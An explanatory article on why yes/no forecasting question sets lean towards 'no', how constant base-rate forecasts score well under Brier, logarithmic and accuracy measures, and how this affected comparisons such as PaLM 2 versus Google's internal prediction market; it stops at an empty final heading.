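# Skewed yes/no forecasting questions and the reward they give to trivial forecasts

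## What score does a forecaster earn without knowing anything about the events?

Yes/no forecasting questions are a common test of how well people and computer programs predict the future. Each question describes an event and a deadline. The forecaster gives the probability that the event will happen by then, and a formula scores that probability once the outcome is known. Research groups and companies now put thousands of these questions to large language models to compare and train them. In many collections, most answers turn out to be "no", often because the questions are about changes that don't happen. A forecaster can do well on such a collection by giving every question the same low probability, without knowing anything about the events.

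In March 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the question *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), with a deadline of 15 May. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Fourteen forecasters together put the chance at 18%, and on 16 May Metaculus resolved (settled) the question as "no". Resolving a question requires a rule, so *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) defines a question as a yes-or-no statement plus a rule that names the source of the answer. One of its questions is whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, and the source is the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August.

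The base rate of a question set is the share of its questions that resolve "yes", and a set is skewed when that share is far from 50%. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues built 8,041 questions from news events, such as whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The base rate was 27.0% among the training questions and 28.5% among the 965 held back for evaluation. Questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" were more skewed in an early 2025 Metaculus tournament, where only 18.8% resolved "yes", according to *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 report by Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters.

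### The scores

Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

The Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, and the score on a question set is the average over its questions. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. The 18% forecast on FrontierMath scored 0.18² = 0.0324. If a model had reached the 40% mark in time, the same forecast would have scored 0.82² = 0.6724.

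The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 18% earns ln 0.82 = −0.198 if the outcome is "no" and ln 0.18 = −1.715 if it is "yes". Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The score has no lower limit, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, with exactly 50% counted as "yes". It ignores how far a forecast is from 50%. The 18% forecast was correct, so its accuracy is 1, and a forecast of 49% would have had the same accuracy.

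Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example in which it rains on only 40% of the days when a forecaster announced a 70% chance, a gap of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups the forecasts into ten bins and averages the size of this gap across them, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

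Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn "yes" question received a higher forecast than a randomly drawn "no" question, with ties counting half. If the forecast was 30% for the one event that happened and 10%, 20% and 40% for three that didn't, the AUC is 2/3, because 30% is higher than two of the other three forecasts. A constant forecast, which gives every question the same probability, ties every comparison, so its AUC is always 0.5.

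A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This list is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners are elected, but it is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two lists correctly but by a small margin, with 0.0085 for the informed list and 0.0099 for the uniform one.

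A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 18% and reports 18% has an expected Brier score of 0.18 × 0.82² + 0.82 × 0.18² = 0.1476. Reporting 0% would worsen it to 0.18, and reporting 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because with the same belief, reports of 0%, 18% and 49% all have an expected accuracy of 82%, so the forecaster has no incentive to report 18%.

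### The constant forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability q to every question in a set with base rate b. Each "yes" question then scores (1 − q)² and each "no" question scores q². Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the expected Brier score:

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b − 2bq + q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The term (q − b)² is the cost of getting the base rate wrong, and it vanishes when q = b. What remains, b(1 − b), is the best score that any constant forecast can reach. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to probability scoring, calls it the score to beat. It shrinks quickly as the set becomes more skewed:

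| Base rate | Best constant forecast | Its Brier score | Its logarithmic score | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | −0.562 | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | −0.325 | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | −0.199 | 95% |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever the base rate. Many researchers therefore use 0.25 as the score of a forecaster without skill, which is right only for a balanced set. When the base rate is 10%, a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual events can score 0.09 by always answering 10%. A base rate of 90% also gives 0.09, because swapping "yes" and "no" leaves b(1 − b) unchanged.

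The forecaster does not need to know the exact base rate either, because an error in it adds only the square of that error to the average Brier score. With b at 10%, answering 15% every time adds just 0.0025. In the question set of Turtel and colleagues, a forecaster that took the 27.0% base rate from the training questions and repeated it on the evaluation questions would score about 0.204, practically the same as with the correct 28.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model they started from, scored 0.186 before training and 0.165 after training with the Brier score. A constant forecast could therefore achieve nearly three quarters of the improvement from 0.25 to the untrained model's score, and a little over half of the improvement to the trained model's. The model's AUC was 0.72 before training and 0.75 after, compared with 0.5 for a constant forecast, so it was not simply repeating a constant.

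The logarithmic score shows the same pattern. Mantic rescales it so that always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering every question with 18.8%, the base rate of the previous tournament, scored 22.3, while Mantic's trained model scored 45.8.

### A set of 1,000 questions

How much is then left for a forecaster to gain by knowing something? Consider an invented set of 1,000 questions. For 900 of them the true chance of "yes" is 5%, and for the other 100 it is 55%. On average 45 of the unlikely events happen and 55 of the likelier ones, which makes 100 in all and a base rate of 10%. Three forecasters answer the whole set. One always gives 50%, another always gives 10%, and a fully informed one gives each question its true chance. Their expected results are:

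| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | −0.325 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every true chance | 0.0675 | −0.247 | 91% | 0 | 0.75 |

(The 10% accuracy of the top row comes from the convention that 50% counts as "yes".)

The informed forecaster's Brier score of 0.0675 is the average of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the 900 questions and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 on the other 100. Moving from 50% to 10% on every question improves the score by 0.16. Knowing which 100 events are likelier, which is all that remains to be known about them, improves it by a further 0.0225. The base rate thus supplies 88% of the total improvement. The informed forecaster's accuracy is 91%, against 90% for the base-rate forecaster, and their calibration errors are the same, so of these measures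 only AUC shows a large difference between them.

The margin is also small enough that the constant 10% forecast could win by chance on a short test. On a set of 100 questions in the same proportions, with independent outcomes, it would beat the fully informed forecaster about 6% of the time.

These figures split the score to beat into two parts:

b(1 − b) = 0.09 = 0.0675 + 0.0225

The 0.0675 is irreducible uncertainty, because even a forecaster who knows that an event has a 55% chance cannot know whether it will happen. The 0.0225 is the variance of the true chances, which is their average squared distance from the base rate: 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.10)². Discrimination can improve the score by at most this amount. If all 1,000 questions had a true chance of 10%, the variance would be zero and the constant forecast would be the best possible.

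Real forecasters never observe true chances, so the example is an idealisation. What counts as irreducible also depends on the date of the forecast and on the evidence available by then. A week before a vote the chances may lie near 50%, and an hour before the result near 0% or 100%. MacKay gives a version of the split that needs only forecasts and outcomes. It groups together all questions that received the same forecast and writes the Brier score as

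b(1 − b) − resolution + calibration error

Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency of "yes" in each group and the base rate. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between that frequency and the forecast. A constant forecast puts all questions into one group, so its resolution is zero and its calibration error is (q − b)², which gives the formula for the constant forecast. The informed forecaster has two groups, with expected frequencies of 5% and 55%, so its resolution is 0.0225, and it has no calibration error.

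MacKay describes departing from the base rate as a bet in which the forecaster stakes the square of each departure and gains if the departures line up with the outcomes. Take a forecaster who also gives 55% to 100 questions and 5% to the rest, but picks the 100 at random. The expected score is 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125, which is 0.0225 worse than answering 10% throughout. If 30 of the 100 picks are right, compared with the ten expected by chance, the score is 0.0925, still slightly worse than answering 10% throughout. The forecasts are too extreme, since only 30% of the picked questions resolve "yes", and about 8% of the others do. Foster and Hart point out that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group removes the calibration error without changing how the questions are sorted. Here, that would lower the score to 0.0856. A forecaster with real but partial knowledge can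 thus score worse than one with none, unless it also knows how reliable its knowledge is.

When a set mixes rare events with open ones, skew also limits the reward for predicting the rare events. Paleka and colleagues take 50 questions with a base rate of 5% and 50 with a base rate of 50%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and answers 50% on the rest scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers their average score on the open questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, and so looks better. On a question with a 5% base rate, perfect foresight improves on always forecasting 5% by only 0.0475 on average.

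### Why a proper scoring rule does not prevent this

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster with a given amount of knowledge gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. This property compares different reports by the same forecaster, so it does not ensure that the score penalises repeating one number. If a forecaster knows only the base rate, the base rate is its honest answer to every question.

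*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction exact by dividing the shortfall of a forecaster that searches for its own evidence into two gaps. The information gap is between the best forecast from all the evidence available on the date and the best forecast from the evidence the forecaster found. The reporting gap is between that second forecast and the probability the forecaster announced. If the true chances in the 1,000-question example are the best forecasts from all available evidence, the forecaster that always answers 10% has a reporting gap of zero, and its whole shortfall of 0.0225 is an information gap.

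Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove the reward for a constant forecast. Across a whole set, a constant forecast's average score equals its expected score on a single event with probability b, and under any strictly proper rule the best forecast for such an event is b. The size of the reward does depend on the rule. In the 1,000-question example, forecasting the base rate achieves 83% of the possible improvement in the logarithmic score and 88% in the Brier score.

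A forecaster can legitimately use the base rate, and would give worse advice by ignoring it. But the base rate describes the composition of the question set, so a score of 0.09 earned by using it is not evidence of insight into the events.

### Training on outcomes

Developers also use these scores to train language models through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The essay *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes the simplest recipe, in which the developer collects questions, stores a summary of the news for each, waits a few months for them to resolve and then starts training. The model sees a question together with material from before a cutoff date, which for the question on Indian tariffs was 15 January 2026. It writes out its reasoning and ends with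 a probability p. Each such attempt is called a rollout. The program then computes the reward from p and the outcome y. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) set the reward at −(p − y)², the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better, and gave −1 to answers without a readable probability. Their model trained on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, seeing each once, in chronological order. In many set-ups, including the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model makes several attempts at the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The model is never shown an event's true probability, only a reward based on an outcome of 0 or 1. On the 1,000 questions above, a model that began by answering 50% every time could raise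 its average reward from −0.25 to −0.09 by learning to answer 10% every time, and from there to −0.0675 at best by learning to tell the questions apart.

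## Why do most forecasting questions resolve "no"?

"Yes" usually requires one particular change before the deadline, while "no" covers every other outcome. This alone favours "no", and the way people choose and word questions adds to the skew.

### Exact conditions

Question writers define events in detail to avoid disputes over the answer, and every detail adds a way for the answer to be "no". *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on whether the EU will publish in its Official Journal, by 31 December 2025, a regulation on end-of-life vehicles that sets a binding minimum of recycled plastic for new vehicle types. A political agreement would not count, nor would a published regulation with a voluntary target. If a question has four conditions, and each has an 80% chance of holding once the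 earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

Numerical thresholds have the same effect. ForecastBench, a public benchmark (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), takes some of its questions from forecasting platforms and generates the rest from public datasets with fixed templates. One of the datasets is ACLED, which counts battles, riots, protests and similar events by country. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports the outcomes of 40 ACLED questions, each covering the next 30 days. Twenty asked whether the count would exceed ten times its average over the past 360 days, and none resolved "yes". The other 20 asked whether the count would rise above its baseline level, and five resolved "yes". Even that is well below half, perhaps because some of the counts, such as Antarctica's, are usually zero and stay there.

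### A deadline

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any given month. It then has a 27% chance of happening within three months and a 72% chance within a year. A question with a three-month deadline will probably resolve "no", even though the event will probably happen within the year.

Some questions reach forecasters only days or weeks before their deadline. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) draws 100 questions from the ForecastBench set of 8 December 2024. One was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024, 23 days away. Another was whether a vaccine for Fusobacterium infection would exist by 15 December, a week away. Many ForecastBench questions seem similarly close to settled. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that half of the questions from forecasting platforms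 had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

### One contest, many questions

Some contests have many possible winners, and a platform may ask a separate yes/no question about each. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) explains that a market on Polymarket consists of one or more conditions that together cover all possible outcomes, and that only one of them may resolve as true. The base rate of "yes" with n conditions is therefore 1/n. The conclave of 100 cardinals is an extreme case, with a base rate of 1%.

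Bosse and colleagues included a question on whether Coco Gauff would be the women's tennis tour's Player of the Year for 2025. A question set that repeats this question for ten players, including the winner, gets one "yes" and nine "no" answers from a single decision. The ten answers are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten answers about unrelated events.

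ForecastBench created the same skew by combining questions. Half of the 1,000 questions in its original set for language models paired two ordinary questions, and forecasters had to give a probability for each of four cases: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Exactly one of the four comes true, so the base rate is 25% whatever the base rate of the original questions.

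### Announcements and alarming news

News often prompts people to write questions. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, built a system that does this automatically. They gave it 2,000 recent news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. For each text, a language model with web search proposed up to seven rough questions, and another model gave each question an exact resolution rule. Further models checked whether the questions were worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. After this filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained. The system wrote them around the start of October 2025, about events between 15 October and 31 December.

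Of these questions, 436 resolved "yes" (29.1%) and 1,058 resolved "no" (70.6%), while the resolving system annulled the other five. Obvious questions do not explain the skew. Only a small fraction of the quick forecasts the system had made as a check on each question were below 2% or above 98%. The five combinations of models that later forecast the whole set also gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, higher than the actual share of "yes" answers.

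Bosse and colleagues noticed, on reading through the results, that one kind of question almost always resolved "no": whether something a large institution had announced would happen within the next three months. One example is whether Canada Post and the postal workers' union CUPW would ratify collective agreements by a certain date. FutureSearch's summary of the work, *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, explains that institutions, particularly governments and the EU, operate on long timelines. An announcement may well make the event more likely in the long run, but it also makes news, so people write the question at the start of a slow process, often with a deadline that suits them. FutureSearch doesn't give a count of how often such questions resolved "no".

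Alarming news leads to questions about dangers that usually don't materialise. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi that track risks, such as "US bank failure by January 31?" and "Pakistan military strike on India by Friday?" Of these, 199 are about conflicts and resolve daily or weekly. Repeating a question multiplies the "no" answers. If a platform asks about a strike every week for a year and it happens in one of those weeks, the platform gets 51 "no" answers and one "yes".

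Several causes can act on the same question. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved stock prices. That same month, a question opened on Metaculus about whether a politician would claim to have lost a major election because of a "deepfake" (a convincing fake image, video or recording). The claim had to come before 2025, and the election had to be in a G20 country with more than three million votes cast. The question later became part of ForecastBench, and in July 2024 the Metaculus community still put the chance of such a claim at 29%.

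Automatic resolution could add wrong "no" answers, because it can easily miss an event that few outlets reported. Bosse and colleagues describe a question that their main resolving model got wrong, on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The model could not settle the question from the absence of search results. However, an expert checked a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found that the system had wrongly resolved only one as "yes" and one as "no". Two errors are too few to rule out a bias, but they show no sign of a large one.

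### Measured base rates

The table below lists base rates for several kinds of question set. The Manifold figures come from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a study of that play-money prediction market. The Polymarket figure is less certain than the others because it comes from an unofficial copy of the company's accuracy page. The Metaculus figure of about 30% comes from FutureSearch, not Metaculus itself.

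| Question set | Date | Share of "yes" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, yes/no markets | 2026 | about 36% | *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* |
| Manifold, markets on wars (1,191) | 2026 | 21.2% | *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* |
| Polymarket, resolved markets | August 2026 | 26.2% | Copy of Polymarket's accuracy page |
| Metaculus, yes/no questions | January 2026 | about 30% | Bosse and colleagues |
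| Metaculus tournament, "Will [event] occur before [date]?" | Early 2025 | 18.8% | Mantic |
| ForecastBench, sample of questions from datasets | April 2026 | 35% | *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* |
| ForecastBench, ACLED questions in that sample (40) | April 2026 | 12.5% | *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* |
| FutureSearch's generated questions (1,499) | October to December 2025 | 29.1% | Bosse and colleagues |
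| Questions generated from news events, evaluation part (965) | 2026 | 28.5% | Turtel and colleagues |

All of these sets lean towards "no". In the larger collections, about 26% to 36% of questions resolve "yes", whether people or language models wrote them. The ACLED figure rests on only five "yes" answers out of 40 questions. Even if those questions were independent, the long-run "yes" rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%.

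The base rate can vary widely between types of question in the same set. On Manifold, 48% of the markets about stocks and 43% of those about elections resolved "yes", compared with 16% of the 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024. In the ACLED sample, a forecaster with no knowledge of any conflict could give 25% to every question about an ordinary increase and 0% to every question about a tenfold one. This would earn a Brier score of 0.094, compared with 0.109 for always answering 12.5%.

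### Questions written after the event

Questions take months to resolve, so some researchers write questions about past events, phrased as if asked beforehand, and test a model that does not know the outcome. Paleka and colleagues warn that such sets tend to lean towards "yes" when the questions come from news reports, because the news covers events that occurred and seldom mentions unremarkable ones that didn't. For example, a report of a factory fire leads to a question about a fire at that factory, but not to questions about the thousands of factories that did not burn.

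A question's details can also reveal its answer. *Are LLMs prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) includes a question about whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. They also found that even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to answer its yes/no questions with over 80% accuracy. That accuracy reflects how much the wording reveals and is not a base rate. Dai and colleagues had added altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, which reduces the lean towards "yes" but leaves the odd details in place.

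Question sets written later from news reports also miss some questions. If a company shuts down early in 2025, the press soon stops writing about it, so such a set will probably not ask about the company's third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

FutureSearch also started mostly from news articles, but it asked about the following months and did not know the answers. The share of its questions that resolved "yes" was 29.1%, which suggests that the lean towards "yes" comes from writing questions after the event, not from using news itself.

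### Questions kept because they have resolved

Researchers can also take old questions from a forecasting platform and keep only those that resolved by some cutoff date. This changes the base rate even if the original questions were sound, because a question can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens but usually can't resolve "no" until its deadline.

In an invented example, 1,000 questions open on the same day, half with a six-month deadline and half with a two-year deadline. In each group, 20% of the events will happen, spread evenly over the time allowed. After six months, the six-month questions have resolved as 100 "yes" and 400 "no". Of the two-year questions, 25 have resolved "yes" and none have resolved "no". A dataset of only the resolved questions therefore has 125 "yes" answers out of 525, a base rate of 23.8% instead of 20%. The overall change is modest, but every two-year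 question in the dataset is a "yes", so a forecaster that knows the cutoff date can answer those questions from their deadlines alone.

Such questions have entered published test sets. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way, so the date gave away the answer. The share was at least 10% in *PROPHET* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), another question set.

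Benchmarks with questions about the real future have a milder version of the problem, because their first results cover only the questions that have already resolved. For ForecastBench, human experts answered 90 questions from forecasting platforms in July 2024. According to Dominus, 57 of them had resolved by August 2026.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the cutoff date. In the example above, this leaves the 500 six-month questions and restores the base rate of 20%. Applying this rule requires the original deadline, which is not always available. For example, Manifold replaces a market's closing date with the resolution date when the market resolves early. The Manifold study has a related weakness because it excluded markets that lasted less than a week. This removes a question that resolved "yes" within days but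 keeps a similar one that resolved "no" at its later deadline. The study also excluded markets with short deadlines, so the net effect on its 36% figure is unclear.

Other questions can resolve early only as "no". Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question as "no", while a "yes" would have had to wait until 2026. A set of questions resolved by 2025 could therefore include this one only with the answer "no". As in the earlier cases, the answer that can come early is the one that means something has changed.

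### "No" and no change

The status-quo outcome is the answer that would be correct if nothing changed. It is usually "no", but this depends on the wording. One ForecastBench question from Metaculus is whether the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana, will account for less than 50% of world banana exports in any year up to 2034. The status-quo outcome is "no", but it would be "yes" if the question were whether the Cavendish will keep at least 50% in every year. It is also "yes" for a ForecastBench template, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, on whether someone will "still hold the world record".

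Rewording can therefore remove the skew towards "no" without affecting the skew towards the status quo. Suppose 100 ministers are in office in January and ten leave by the end of the year. A question writer could ask of each minister "Will X still be in office on 31 December?" or "Will X leave office by 31 December?" The writer could also use the first wording for half of the ministers and the second for the other half, with five departures in each half. The last two columns of the table give the Brier scores of the best constant forecast and of a forecaster that always gives 90% to whichever answer means no change.

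| Wording | Share of "yes" | Share with no change | Best constant forecast | 90% on no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Still in office?" | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "Leave office?" | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Half of each | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The mixed wording splits the set evenly between "yes" and "no", so a constant forecast can score no better than 0.25. The other forecaster still scores 0.09 without any information about individual ministers, because it only needs to identify which answer means that the minister stays. The base rates measured above count only "yes" answers, so they do not show how often nothing changed.

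A set of questions can also lean strongly towards "no" when there is no status quo to favour. For example, after a pope dies, a set might ask about each of 100 cardinals whether he will be elected. The office is vacant, so no cardinal's election would leave things as they are. Each question is likely to resolve "no" only because there are 99 other candidates.

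## How can a habit of guessing low pass for forecasting skill?

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the pooled results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

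Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, without studying the weather. Finley did have some skill, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. But 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms, so his warnings lost him more correct answers than they gained.

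In November of that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that treats tornadoes and quiet periods separately. It takes the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracts the share of quiet periods for which he had raised a false alarm. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52, while always saying "no tornado" scores 0.

### A language model against Google's prediction market

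The same problem appeared in an early test of language models. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) compared PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, with GleanGen, a prediction market inside Google where more than 2,000 employees trade a virtual currency on whether events will happen. Removing questions about Google itself left 341 events in a test set and 351 in a validation set, of which 211 resolved "no" and 140 "yes".

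PaLM 2's training data ended in July 2022, so the study took all forecasts as of 1 August 2022, when the model and the market had roughly equal information. 78 of the validation events were open on that date. The plain prompt gave PaLM 2 the event, its exact condition, the deadline and some background, and asked for a probability. Five other prompts used strategies that help human forecasters, such as breaking the event into steps or starting from the frequency of similar past events, and a sixth came from an earlier study.

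The table gives the scores, where lower is better. The scores for the two constant forecasts at the bottom were calculated by assuming that 20 of the 78 events resolved "yes", a figure explained below.

| Forecaster | Brier score | On "yes" events | On "no" events | Class-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| Plain prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
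| With news headlines | 0.124 | 0.335 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| Prompt from an earlier study | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| Arguments for both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 | 0.216 |
| Frequency of similar events | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Average of several personas | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.154 | 0.186 |
| Breakdown into steps | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 | 0.205 |
| Always 25.6% | 0.191 | 0.553 | 0.066 | 0.309 |
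| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The plain prompt beat the market, and every strategy made the model's score worse. Both results surprised Pratt and colleagues, who suspected that the plain prompt did well because PaLM 2 tends to answer it with low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen, and that the strategies hurt the score by raising those probabilities.

To check this, the paper introduced the Weighted Brier Score, a class-weighted version that averages the score on "yes" events and the score on "no" events. The 20 or so events that happened therefore count as much as all the others together. On this score, the market comes first with 0.175, and the plain prompt falls to fourth with 0.196. For forecasts of only 0% or 100%, the class-weighted score is Peirce's measure on another scale. Finley would get (1 − 0.52)/2 = 0.24, and someone who always said "no tornado"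 would get 0.5.

Pratt and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities to the same events when it first wrote out a rationale. In the other, they reversed every event, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". A consistent forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. PaLM 2's averages were 25.3% for the original events and about 60.3% for the reversed ones, which add up to only 86%, so the model gave low probabilities to events and to their opposites alike.

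### How much of the score does low guessing explain?

These tests show that PaLM 2 had the habit, but not that the habit produced its score. Knowing how many of the 78 events happened helps to check that, and the number can be calculated from the published scores. The market scored 0.2592 on "yes" events, 0.0901 on "no" events and 0.1334 overall, which is possible only if 20 of the 78 events (25.6%) resolved "yes". The same calculation gives 20 for four of the strategies and 19 for the plain prompt.

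With 20 "yes" answers, the best constant forecast scores 0.191. PaLM 2 scored 0.122 with the plain prompt, so it must have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones to some extent. Its training data could also have included a few outcomes. Pratt and colleagues learned the model's cutoff date through private correspondence. Paleka and colleagues warn that such dates may cover only the main training data, and that later stages of training can reveal later events.

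The reversed events offer another way to test this. Averaging each event's direct forecast with the one implied by its reversed question cancels a habit of giving low numbers. The direct forecasts scored 0.122 and the implied ones 0.181, for an average of 0.152. An average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their scores, and the 14-point gap between the two sets improves the score by at least another 0.005. Without this habit, PaLM 2 would therefore have scored 0.147 or better, still clearly beating the constant forecast.

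Low guessing helps explain why the model beat the market. With the plain prompt, the model's average forecast was 25.3%, close to the share of events that happened. The market's average was 32.8%, about 7.2 points too high. Lowering every market forecast by 7.2 points would have improved the market's score by 0.072² ≈ 0.005, a little under half of the 0.011 gap between it and the model.

The ranking also depends on the base rate, because the model did better on events that didn't happen and the market did better on those that did. If their scores on each kind of event stayed the same, the model would lead only when fewer than about 33% of events resolved "yes". The share was 26% among the 78 open events but 40% in the full validation set. At 40%, the market would have scored 0.158 and the model 0.166. When Pratt and colleagues repeated the comparison on the separate test set, the plain prompt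 led by more, with 0.106 against 0.141.

Their suggestion that the strategies raised the probabilities without making the model a worse forecaster is only partly right. It fits the persona average well, which was much better than the plain prompt on "yes" events and much worse on "no" events, and scored better overall under class weighting. However, arguing both sides was no better on "yes" events and clearly worse on "no" events, and starting from the frequency of similar events was worse on both. Higher probabilities alone would have improved the scores on "yes" events, so these two strategies must have damaged the forecasts in some other way.

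### What calibration and averages hide

Calibration can also favour an uninformative forecast. In the conclave example, giving every cardinal the same 1% chance was better calibrated than picking out front-runners. Splitting the Brier score by outcome shows that the list with front-runners is more useful. On the cardinal who becomes pope, it scores 0.81 and the uniform list scores 0.98, while both score below 0.001 on the other 99. Paleka and colleagues note that calibration can mislead in this way even when the events are independent.

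The mix of rare events and coin-flip questions is harder to diagnose. A forecaster who predicted every rare event perfectly looked worse than one who knew only the base rate of those events but did somewhat better on the coin-flip questions. Splitting the scores by outcome does not help. If the second forecaster's improvement on the coin-flip questions is the same for both outcomes, it scores 0.218 on "yes" questions and 0.053 on "no" questions, while the first scores 0.227 and 0.086 (lower is better). The first forecaster's skill shows only when the rare events are scored separately, where it scores 0 and the second scores 0.0475.

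When types of question are scored separately, each score should be compared with that of a constant forecast chosen for that type. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, that resolved in October and November 2025. For four categories, the table compares the score of Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five models, with the score of the best constant forecast, calculated from that category's share of "yes" answers.

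| Category | Questions | Share of "yes" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 24 | 20.8% | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36.2% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Sports | 83 | 34.9% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 27.3% | 0.240 | 0.198 |

The model's best Brier score in the table was on elections, but that score is no evidence of skill, because a constant forecast would have done slightly better. The difference of 0.007 is too small to mean much with only 24 election questions. The model's scores on entertainment and sports were worse, but there it clearly beat a constant forecast.

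### Do newer models still lean towards "no"?

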